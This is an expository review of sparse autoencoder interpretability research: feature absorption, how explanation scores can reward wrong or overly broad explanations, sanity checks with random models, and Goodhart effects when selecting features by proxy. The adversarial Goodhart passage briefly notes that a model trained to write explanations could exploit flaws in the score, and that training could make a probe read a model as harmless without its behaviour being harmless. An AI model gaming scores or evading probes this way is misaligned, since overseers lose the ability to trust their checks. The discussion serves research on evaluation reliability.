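These results are largely independent of how the SAE found the feature. The SAE is trained on the model's activations but not on what the model later does with them, so training doesn't force an "Arabic" feature to promote Arabic output. The researchers also shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could not make much sense of the rest. Regularities in the text alone would therefore not have produced the same set of features.

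Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked these features because they were easy to analyse. They expected simple proxies to be difficult to define for most other features, such as one for text about fantasy games. The correlations of 0.38 to 0.80 therefore come from unusually favourable cases. For a concept like formality, a researcher who reads the examples where the proxy and the feature disagree often can't tell which is wrong, because no character set defines formality.

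### An exact label and a feature with gaps

Even the DNA and base64 formulas only approximate the context they stand for. A word's first letter can be defined exactly, so it provides a stricter test. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to name.

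For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the new word and tested it on words left out of its training data. Then, from SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for the model, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features each, they picked the feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Choosing the feature by how well it classified words gave nearly the same results.

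Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE matched the probe's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall, while those with many active features tended to have first-letter features with low precision and high recall. On average, the best scores came with 25 to 50 active features per token in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The optimum also varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest SAEs.

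Feature 6510 in layer 3 looks like a good "starts with S" feature, with an F1 score of 0.81. In a list of S-words that Chanin and colleagues tested, it was active on every word except "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active there instead. The probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the information is present in the activations.

Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But on "short" it is about five times as active as the main feature usually is, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, while ablating any other feature had little effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the S direction from feature 1085 before ablating the rest of it.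 The feature for "short" indicated the first letter in place of the main feature, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption.

In ordinary splitting, one general feature becomes several narrower ones that are easy to describe. Another SAE, for example, has separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", which together cover the whole concept. After absorption, by contrast, the general feature appears to cover the whole concept but has exceptions that its label doesn't mention.

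### Why training produces the gaps

The penalty on feature activity causes this. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with separate features for the word and its first letter would need both to be active. If the feature for "short" also contains the S direction, the SAE needs only that feature, which lowers the penalty.

Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simplified case. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", perpendicular to each other and each of length 1. The amount of absorption is δ, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The encoder directions, which determine when the two features are active, are

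e₁ = f₁ − δf₂ and e₂ = f₂,

and the decoder directions, which determine what they contribute to the reconstruction, are

d₁ = f₁ and d₂ = f₂ + δf₁.

On an S-word other than "short", the activations are f₁, so the first feature has activity 1 and the second has 0. On "short", the activations are f₁ + f₂. The first feature now has activity 1 − δ and the second has 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂.

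The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total activity on "short" falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. If "short" has probability p and other S-words have probability q, the expected penalty is proportional to p(2 − δ) + q. The penalty is lowest at δ = 1, where the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short".

Even if every decoder direction had to have length 1, a single combined feature could represent "short" with activity √2 (about 1.41) rather than 2. Lowering the penalty therefore does not require d₂ to grow longer as δ rises, though the proof allows it.

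Simulations gave the same result. Chanin and colleagues created data from four known directions and trained an SAE with four features on it. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorption pattern described in the proof. Absorption was only partial when the strength of the general direction varied. In one example, the general feature's activity fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when the specific direction was present, and in another to zero. Partial absorption also occurred when the specific direction appeared on its own 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require perfect overlap.

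### Detecting absorption

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first identify the main feature or features for a letter, adding another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splitting, as with "l" and "L", from counting as absorption. They then find words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main features. For each word, they estimate how much ablating each active feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter. They count the word as absorbed if one feature has a clearly larger effect than any other and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

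They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer active per token. Their method probably undercounts absorption because it ignores words where several features share the absorbed role or the main feature is still weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it will answer. Newer versions therefore replace ablation with a calculation of how much each feature contributes in the probe's direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses such a measure, which also captures partial absorption, and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

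### Can a different SAE avoid the problem?

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports absorption outside spelling too. In a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-feature SAE had a feature that was active on "she", "girl" and female names. In a 1,000-feature SAE, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own feature.

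Their remedy is to train nested SAEs. The first group of features has to reconstruct the activations without the later, more specialised groups, so a general feature in that group can't stop firing on "Lily" just because a later feature covers that word. On the first-letter task with 40 active features per token, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. It explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70% compared with 72%.

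*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that features active on a short prompt often become inactive when an adjective is added. Nested SAEs show broadly the same trend, although they should behave differently if absorption were the main cause.

Allowing more features to be active also reduces absorption, at a price. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. In SAEs with about 65,000 features, they counted how often a more specific feature was active while the main first-letter features were not:

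| Active features per token | Tokens where only a specific feature is active | Specificity of the main feature |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% | 0.80 |
| 160 | 4% | 0.42 |
| 640 | 0% | 0.16 |

At 640, the main feature for a letter was active on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters. Absorption had disappeared because the features had become much less selective.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also examined why the main feature is inactive on the words it misses. In the sparsest of these SAEs, the encoder gave the feature a positive value on 85–96% of those words, compared with 2–12% for a random feature. The first-letter signal was present, but the SAE discarded it because other features had higher values.

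Reconstruction error is an unreliable guide to how many features should be active. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data with 50 known directions, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed only five active features, a trained SAE that mixed correlated directions had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with exactly the right directions, so training would favour the wrong features. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features.

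"Absorption" can also mean that a general direction replaces the specific ones altogether. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this gives a lower loss. Suppose k members of a family, such as kinds of fruit, are active together, and each differs from the shared "fruit" direction by an amount α. Representing them separately adds λk to the loss, where λ is the penalty per active feature. Using only the shared direction adds λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so the loss is lower when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). SAEs for a small open model showed the predicted pattern across families of nouns, although the comparison did not fully control for word frequency. This result supports the general idea that sparsity changes how an SAE represents hierarchies, but the study did not measure gaps like the one at "short".

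### When the exact label is the wrong concept

Absorption doesn't explain every mismatch with the first letter. Zhang, Lin and colleagues took 36 SAEs and, for each letter, found the most selective feature that still covered most of the letter's tokens. Only 5% of these features approximately matched the letter. In 55% of cases, the feature covered nearly all of the letter's tokens but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens often had the letter in second place, and the feature for B was also active on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox". These features seem to encode a similar but broader category, something like "the letter near the start".

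The tokens the features missed were mostly from languages other than English, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", and no other feature had absorbed them. The probe was also much less accurate on these tokens, which suggests that the model represents their first letter only weakly. The model may not treat all words that start with B alike, even though "starts with B" describes the text exactly.

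Absorption doesn't explain why feature 125483 in Llama is active on many times fewer tokens than a feature for long, "fancy" words would be. Features for particular words could have taken over some of its activity, but even an absorption rate of 49%, which Bussmann and colleagues measured for a standard SAE, would only about halve the number of tokens on which it is active.

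## How can a wrong explanation of a feature score well?

Neuronpedia describes feature 125483 in Llama as responding to long, "fancy" words, but the feature is inactive on nearly all such words. An explanation with this fault can still score well because most scoring methods test whether the explanation fits the text that activates the feature, and few properly test whether the feature is active on text that fits the explanation.

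EleutherAI, a research group that released open-source tools for scoring explanations in 2024, illustrates the possible faults with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad. Every activation fits it, so specificity is 100%, but the feature is inactive on most occurrences of "stop", so sensitivity is low. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out the activations after "won't". Surface proxies tend to be too broad, since a property such as word length covers far more text than most features respond to.

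### How researchers score explanations

The simplest way to score an explanation is to show raters the passages on which a feature is most active and ask whether the explanation fits them. The raters may be people or, as in Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet, another language model. Their answers estimate specificity. Because every passage in the test activates the feature, making an explanation broader can raise its score but never lower it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of dogs and cats. The explanation "animals" gets the same perfect score as "pets" because the raters never see the pictures of bears and flamingos that don't activate the neuron.

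In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a second method, simulation, to score explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 reads the explanation and a passage, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations across all tokens. Simulation can penalise a broad explanation, because a simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" will be wrong on each one where the neuron is inactive. The size of the penalty depends on how many such tokens are in the test. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, also note that the simulator is itself an opaque model, so a high score may reflect its skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the explanation.

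Simulation is also expensive. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that scoring a million features this way with GPT-4o mini would cost $4,700, compared with $125 for the simpler methods of detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and picks out which of a set of whole passages should activate the feature. For each feature, EleutherAI used 50 passages that activated it, spread evenly over the range of activation strengths, and 20 random passages that did not.

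In fuzzing, a language model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. EleutherAI used 70 passages per feature. In 50 of them, the marked tokens were ones that activated the feature, and in the other 20 they were random inactive tokens. Fuzzing should therefore catch an explanation that fits the passage but not the tokens, such as "legal documents" for a feature that is active only on "hereby". In EleutherAI's own tests, however, the language models were very bad at rejecting the wrongly marked passages.

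For both detection and fuzzing, EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct examples that the model accepts and the share of incorrect examples that it rejects. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores.

Detection is weak because its inactive passages are random. Few of them contain the word "stop", so a model that accepts every "stop" makes almost no mistakes, and the broad explanation scores nearly as well as the correct one. EleutherAI acknowledges this bias and suggests harder counterexamples, such as passages that activate a similar feature.

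Another option is to have a language model write new passages from the explanation and check whether they activate the feature. When EleutherAI did this for 300 explanations, a significant fraction produced no passages that activated the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia. One explanation described a feature as responding to instructions for web development, but passages written from it did not activate the feature, which responds to code in the Dart programming language. Another described a feature as responding to third-person singular verbs, but the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. This test can miss explanations that are too narrow, though. If a feature activates on "stop" after both "don't" and "won't", but the explanation mentions only "don't", every passage written from the explanation will activate the feature, and the test will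 miss the activations after "won't".

### Early warnings

Researchers knew about these problems before they applied the methods to SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues read the sentences from three data sets that most strongly activated neuron 221 of BERT, an earlier language model. Each data set's top sentences suggested a different interpretation.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked the simulation scores of Bills and colleagues. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8, about the top 0.6%. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit the explanation, and they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the fitting words. A neuron explained as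 "days of the week", for instance, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another. On average, the explanation fitted 50% of the neuron's activations, and the F1 score was 0.56. Within this group, explanations with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (correlation −0.1).

Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a calculation. Bills and colleagues computed each score on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. A neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top passages all contain "2000" and fit the explanation, so the error can show up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%.

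### A worked example with long words

The same thing can happen with word length. Suppose a list has 1,000 words, of which 250 are long. A feature is active on only 20 words, all of them long technical terms, and a researcher explains it as "long words". The table shows how this explanation scores on several common measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 20 of the 20 active words are long | 100% |
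| AUC | (750 + 230/2) / 980 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy | (20 + 750) / 1,000 | 0.77 |
| Correlation | (20 × 750) / √(250 × 750 × 20 × 980) | 0.25 |
| F1 score | harmonic mean of 100% and 8% | 0.15 |
| Sensitivity | 20 of the 250 long words are active | 8% |
| Overlap (IoU) | 20 active long words / 250 words that are active or long | 0.08 |

The AUC is the chance that the explanation ranks a random active word above a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. Every active word is long, so each one ranks above the 750 short inactive words and ties with the 230 long inactive ones. The intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words that are both active and long, divided by the number that are active, long, or both.

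On the same 1,000 words, a researcher who reports specificity or AUC would conclude that the explanation is good, while one who reports sensitivity or IoU would conclude that it is nearly useless. The contrast would be greater for a rarer feature. If the feature were active on only one long word, the AUC would still be 0.88, but the IoU would fall to 0.004.

Correlation gives a reasonable warning here, but only when the researcher computes it on the whole list. Suppose the researcher instead follows the practice of Bills and colleagues and scores the explanation on the 20 active words and 20 random ones. About five of the random words will be long and inactive, and 15 will be short. The correlation is now

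(20 × 15) / √(25 × 15 × 20 × 20) ≈ 0.77.

The feature and the explanation have not changed, but the sample omits most of the evidence against the explanation. The full list contains 230 long inactive words and 20 long active ones, while the sample contains only 5 long inactive words and 20 long active ones.

Feature 125483 resembles this example. If words of three or more syllables are as common elsewhere as they are in Lincoln's sentence, the feature's density implies that it activates on at most about 2% of them, however well the explanation fits its strongest activations.

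### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which measures can detect explanations that are too broad or too narrow. They took units with explanations they considered correct, altered the labels that record which inputs fit the explanation, and checked whether the score fell. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that have it, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random inputs that lack it, doubling the number of labelled inputs, to imitate an explanation that is too broad.

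They applied the tests to 18 measures, on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. A measure passed if the damage lowered the score noticeably (by more than 0.001) for over 90% of units in every test. Five measures passed:

- correlation
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but does not subtract the averages first
- the F1 score
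- IoU
- AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold

The main reason for the failures is that many units are rarely active. For a feature that is active on one token in 1,000 and matches its explanation exactly, the expected scores are easy to work out:

| Measure | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
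| Sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 score | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes because 998 or 999 of every 1,000 tokens are still inactive and unlabelled, and these all count as successes. AUC compares active tokens with inactive tokens in general, so one extra label among 999 inactive tokens barely changes it either. The F1 score and IoU leave out tokens that are both inactive and unlabelled, so doubling the labels affects them equally whether the feature is common or rare. When Oikarinen and colleagues simulated units active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except specificity passed the extra-labels test, but SAE features are usually much rarer.

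Balanced accuracy, EleutherAI's measure for detection and fuzzing, dropped for only 54% of real units in the extra-labels test. AUC, which other researchers use for the same tasks, dropped for 59%. Both measures are therefore poor at detecting an explanation that is too broad.

Sampling can also make a good measure miss errors. With extra labels, the correlation over all inputs fell for 99.9% of real units. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on 25 of the most active inputs and 25 random ones, it fell for only 60%. For a concept that occurs once in 1,000 inputs, the chance that any of the 25 random inputs receives an extra label is about 2.5%, so in most cases all the extra labels fall outside the sample and the score cannot change. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues had used rank correlation with the same kind of sampling, and that score also fell for only 60% of units.

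Researchers sample this way because a feature like number 88705, which is active on about one token in 1,700, would usually be inactive throughout a random sample of a few hundred tokens, making it impossible to compute a correlation. Weighting the random words by how common they are partly corrects the correlation. In the worked example, each of the 20 random words would stand for 49 inactive words, which brings the correlation back to roughly 0.25. But weighting can't account for long inactive words if the sample contains none.

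In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested how well each measure ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones for units whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, ordinary correlation scored highest at 0.88, while correlation on top and random inputs scored 0.66. They consider their two label tests a minimum requirement, so a measure that passes could still mislead in other ways.

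Researchers use "precision" and "recall" in opposite ways, so "high precision" can mean either that nearly all of a feature's activations fit the explanation or that the feature is active on nearly all the text that fits. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the explanation as a prediction of the feature's activity, so their "recall" is what Templeton and colleagues call specificity, and their "precision" is sensitivity. Huang and colleagues and EleutherAI use the words the same way. Chanin and colleagues, in their study of first letters, treated the feature as a prediction of the concept, so their "precision" is specificity. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, do the same in a measure they call purity.

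### Scoring without reading the explanation

Even a well-chosen measure can give high scores for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested how well simple rules could do on public scoring data when they relied only on how the test items were built.

In Neuronpedia's fuzzing data for GPT-2 small, correctly marked passages have 1.9 marks on average and wrongly marked ones 3.6. This difference is an unintended result of the code, which marks tokens in the correctly marked passages only where the activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum, but bases the number of wrong marks on all active tokens. Chen wrote a rule that is given the number of marks in the wrongly marked passages and rejects every passage with that number. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the explanations. A rule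 that estimated the number from the passages still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

These results do not show that the language models used the same shortcut. When Chen gave the correct and incorrect passages the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score dropped to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. Chen also found no evidence that the shortcuts had put features or SAEs in the wrong order. Still, the results make a score hard to interpret on its own, because 0.84 can seem good even though counting marks gives 0.97.

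Simulation has a different shortcut, which matters more for surface proxies. Chen splits the correlation between real and predicted activations into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. The share of the variance in real activations that lies between passages is η², and the same share for the predictions is η̂². If a simulator predicts the same value for every token in a passage, η̂ is 1 and the within-passage term is zero. The score can then be as high as η without any information about which tokens in a passage activate the feature.

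For 400 neurons from OpenAI's data, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. Knowing exactly how active each neuron was on each passage as a whole would therefore have predicted its activation on individual tokens better than GPT-4 did. An explanation such as "formal legal text" may get most of its score just by identifying the kind of document in which a feature is active.

One useful control is to give the scoring model an explanation from a different feature. Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, on passages cut so that a token's position did not reveal its activation. The average correlation was 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 with the shuffled ones, and 0.285 of the 0.331 came from differences within passages. Jev was clearly using the explanations. But an explanation from another feature is usually wrong about everything,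 so it is easy to outscore. On a feature for technical terms, "long words" would score much better than a shuffled explanation, and this control would not show that it is wrong.

### Strength, luck and coherence

Detection and fuzzing test only whether a feature is active, so they can also miss errors about how strongly it is active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests this with 80 artificial features, each with a high, a middle and a zero level of activation. Each method scored the correct explanation of every feature against one that swapped the high and middle levels. Yes-or-no methods, including one modelled on fuzzing, scored the correct explanation higher for at most 22 features, while a method that used rough levels of strength did so for 67. Yes-or-no scoring might therefore fail to distinguish the explanation "more active on longer words" from its opposite if the feature would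 be active on the same words under both.

Chance also affects the score. In the worked example, the 20 random words could easily include three long ones instead of five, giving a correlation of 0.86, or seven, giving 0.69. Van der Ben and colleagues studied SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the explanations and the wording of the explanations, and compared the effects with the differences between three types of SAE. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

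Despite this instability, the mean score over a few hundred features stayed fairly steady, but the ten features with the best simulation scores in one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another draw from the same texts. Detection was the most stable method overall, and fuzzing was unreliable under every kind of variation, even when only the wording of the explanation changed. Van der Ben and colleagues studied only whether scores are consistent. A consistent score could still be wrong, for example by favouring explanations that are too broad.

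An explanation score also depends on how recognisable a feature's passages are. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), Paulo and Belrose score features by intruder detection, in which a judge must find the one passage in a group that does not activate the feature. The judge never sees an explanation. Across features, the results from language-model judges still correlated with fuzzing scores (0.74) and detection scores (0.59). Features with coherent passages thus tend to get high explanation scores, which is reasonable if the aim is to find interpretable features. But because a high score partly reflects the feature itself, it is weaker evidence that the particular explanation is right.

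### Does a high score show that the model learned something?

An explanation can describe a feature's activity correctly and still be wrong about the model. Readers usually take "this feature responds to the word 'short'" to mean that training gave the model a representation of that word. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on models that had learned little or nothing.

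They used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- a model with random weights but the original token embeddings
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control that kept the trained weights but received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

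No feature can respond consistently to a token in the control, because the token has a different embedding every time it occurs. In the random models, each token still has a fixed embedding, even if it is meaningless.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on layers throughout each model and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and did the fuzzing. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at every layer tested, while the control's scores stayed near chance. A good fuzzing score therefore showed that a feature responded consistently to something in the text, but not that the model had learned anything.

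Bricken and colleagues had found the opposite in their one-layer model, where explanation scores clearly separated the trained version from a random one. The two results are compatible because Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for the random versions of their smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Comparing a trained model with a random one is therefore informative in some settings, but researchers cannot assume the result without running the comparison.

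Heap and colleagues expected the random models to have simpler features, and they used token entropy to check. For each feature, they took the passages that activated it most strongly and calculated the share p_t of its total activation that fell on each distinct token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log p_t.

A feature active only on "short" has an entropy of 0, and a feature whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3, using base-2 logarithms. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers respond more to meaning and less to individual words. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise. Many of their features responded to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to explain and to score.

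This may explain why the scores were so similar. A random network gives every occurrence of "short" a similar starting point, and an SAE can find the resulting pattern. "The word 'short'" then correctly describes when the feature is active. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve or even amplify the sparse structure already present in language, but they leave the cause open.

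They also caution that entropy is not a direct measure of how abstract a feature is. The features in their own control had consistently high entropy although they responded to noise. A feature that was active on every word of more than ten letters would also have very high entropy, because its activation would be spread over thousands of tokens, yet a program could predict its activity by counting letters. High entropy therefore does not show that a feature depends on meaning, although low entropy is good evidence that it depends on particular tokens.

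### Random parts in the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values, and in a second they did the same with the encoder. In a third, the decoder directions could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

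For 200 features from each SAE, GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation from up to 15 of the most active passages, then used it to classify 50 activating and 50 random passages. Accuracy averaged 0.87 for the third version and 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The third version's features had explanations such as "terms related to measurements and quantities", which sound as if the SAE had learned successfully.

The comparison is less damaging than it seems from the two numbers, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in new, learned directions. The encoder was also free to learn, and when it was completely random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Still, a score near 0.9 doesn't establish that the SAE found the model's own units, since directions tied to random starting points score almost as high. Korznikov and colleagues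 present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

They also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions, so they could check which ones an SAE recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common directions.

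### Could a surface rule explain the feature?

None of these scores compares an explanation with a simpler alternative. If the explanation is "formal legal language", a high score doesn't show whether "words of more than ten letters" would have scored just as well. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly on a random sample of features.

They trained several SAEs with 65,536 features each on a middle layer of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, and sampled 1,000 features from each SAE. For every feature, a judge read ten passages that strongly activated it, each from a different document, without knowing which SAE the feature came from. A feature passed if at least six of the ten passages shared a stable meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could fully explain them.

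In an ordinary SAE, which reconstructs the activations of single tokens, 17.2% of features passed. Wang and colleagues also trained an SAE on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, which makes any single word less important, and 34.8% of its features passed. The proportion of features that encode more than surface patterns therefore depends partly on whether the SAE is trained on single tokens or on passages.

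A feature can fail because it follows a surface rule or because its passages have nothing recognisable in common. The published percentages do not separate these reasons, so we cannot assume that the 82.8% of features that failed in the ordinary SAE all encode surface statistics. The judge sees only ten passages on which a feature activates strongly, so a feature can pass if those passages are coherent, even if it is inactive on most of the text that its concept covers. A feature that follows a surface rule can also pass if the judge does not detect the rule. Fixed phrases and punctuation are easy to see in ten passages, but a difference of one or two letters in average word length is hard to see without computing it.

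## When does selecting features by a proxy make the proxy less reliable?

A researcher who wants a formality feature can compute the average word length of every text and search an SAE for the feature whose activation correlates best with it. Even if word length is a fair guide to whether most features track formality, it may be a poor guide for the feature the search selects. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways optimising a proxy can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

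### Four ways to lose the link

The regressional variant requires only that the proxy be imperfect. In the simplest model, the proxy M is the goal G plus random noise:

M = G + noise

A case with a very high score on the proxy M probably has a high value of the goal G, but noise probably also raised its score, so G tends to be lower than M suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure.

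In the earlier example, formality and technical vocabulary vary independently across texts, and average word length is their sum. A feature that tracks formality perfectly has a correlation of 0.71 with word length. If the SAE also contains a feature that tracks word length perfectly, the search selects that feature because its correlation with word length is 1, although its correlation with formality is only 0.71. A larger SAE is more likely to contain such a feature, so searching more features can lead to selecting one that tracks formality less well.

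In the extremal variant, the highest values of the proxy come from unusual conditions, where its usual relation to the target no longer holds. The web pages with the longest average words are probably lists of web addresses or chemical names rather than the most formal prose. Reading only the passages that activate a feature most strongly can mislead in a similar way. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature is active almost entirely on Arabic text at high activations, but mostly on other text at its weakest activations.

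The causal variant occurs when someone changes the proxy and expects the goal to change with it. "Sir, I beg to ask for your aid" is formal and averages 2.75 letters per word, while "Absolutely unbelievable weekend, everybody!" is informal and averages 9.5. A researcher who steers a model towards longer words may therefore get longer words without more formality. Intervening one step earlier may not help either. If formal writers use longer words because they choose Latin vocabulary, forcing a model to use Latin vocabulary will lengthen its words without necessarily changing its tone.

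In the adversarial variant, another party adapts to the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a bounty on cobras in colonial India, perhaps only a legend, that led people to breed them. In interpretability, training a model to write high-scoring explanations rewards it for exploiting any flaw in the score, such as a bias towards broad explanations. Developers could also train a language model until a probe classifies its activations as harmless, without making its behaviour harmless.

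### Correlation and intervention

The causal variant matters for SAEs because researchers usually find features by correlation and then use them for steering or ablation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared features' correlation scores with their causal effects on four pairs of models and SAEs. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

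Guo and colleagues chose that example after the fact, but their wider results show the same pattern. They fitted a linear probe to predict the model's output from a feature's activity, then used it to predict the effect of ablating the feature. The probe got the direction of the change right in only 17–35% of cases. The rate can fall below 50% because the probe uses only the final token, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens. Predictions based on how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations were right in 91–97% of cases.

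They also prove that the problem extends beyond this probe. Ordinary texts show how a model responds only to the activation patterns those texts produce. Two models could give identical outputs for all of those patterns and still respond in opposite ways to an edit that moves activations outside that range. Without further assumptions about the model, no statistic computed from the texts alone can determine the size or direction of such an edit's effect.

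### How good is the best match by chance?

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, none of them related to word length, and a researcher measures each feature's correlation with word length on 200 texts. The correlations will differ from zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√200, or 0.07, and the largest will be much higher than that.

To find the typical maximum, let q be the chance that a single feature exceeds some correlation r. The chance that none of the features does is (1 − q)^16,384, which equals one half when q is about 0.000042. A normal variable exceeds its mean by 3.93 standard deviations with that probability, so

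r ≈ 3.93 / √200 ≈ 0.28.

Half of all such searches would therefore find a feature with a correlation above 0.28, even though no feature is related to word length. One search in 20 would find a correlation above 0.32. If the researcher also accepts negative correlations, the typical maximum is 0.29.

Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, prove that this kind of approximation works for large samples when extreme values are rare. They propose comparing a discovery with the 90th or 95th percentile of the largest correlation that chance would produce. By that standard, a "word length feature" with a correlation of 0.30 on 200 texts would not be impressive. The largest chance correlation also rises quickly if the researcher can combine several features.

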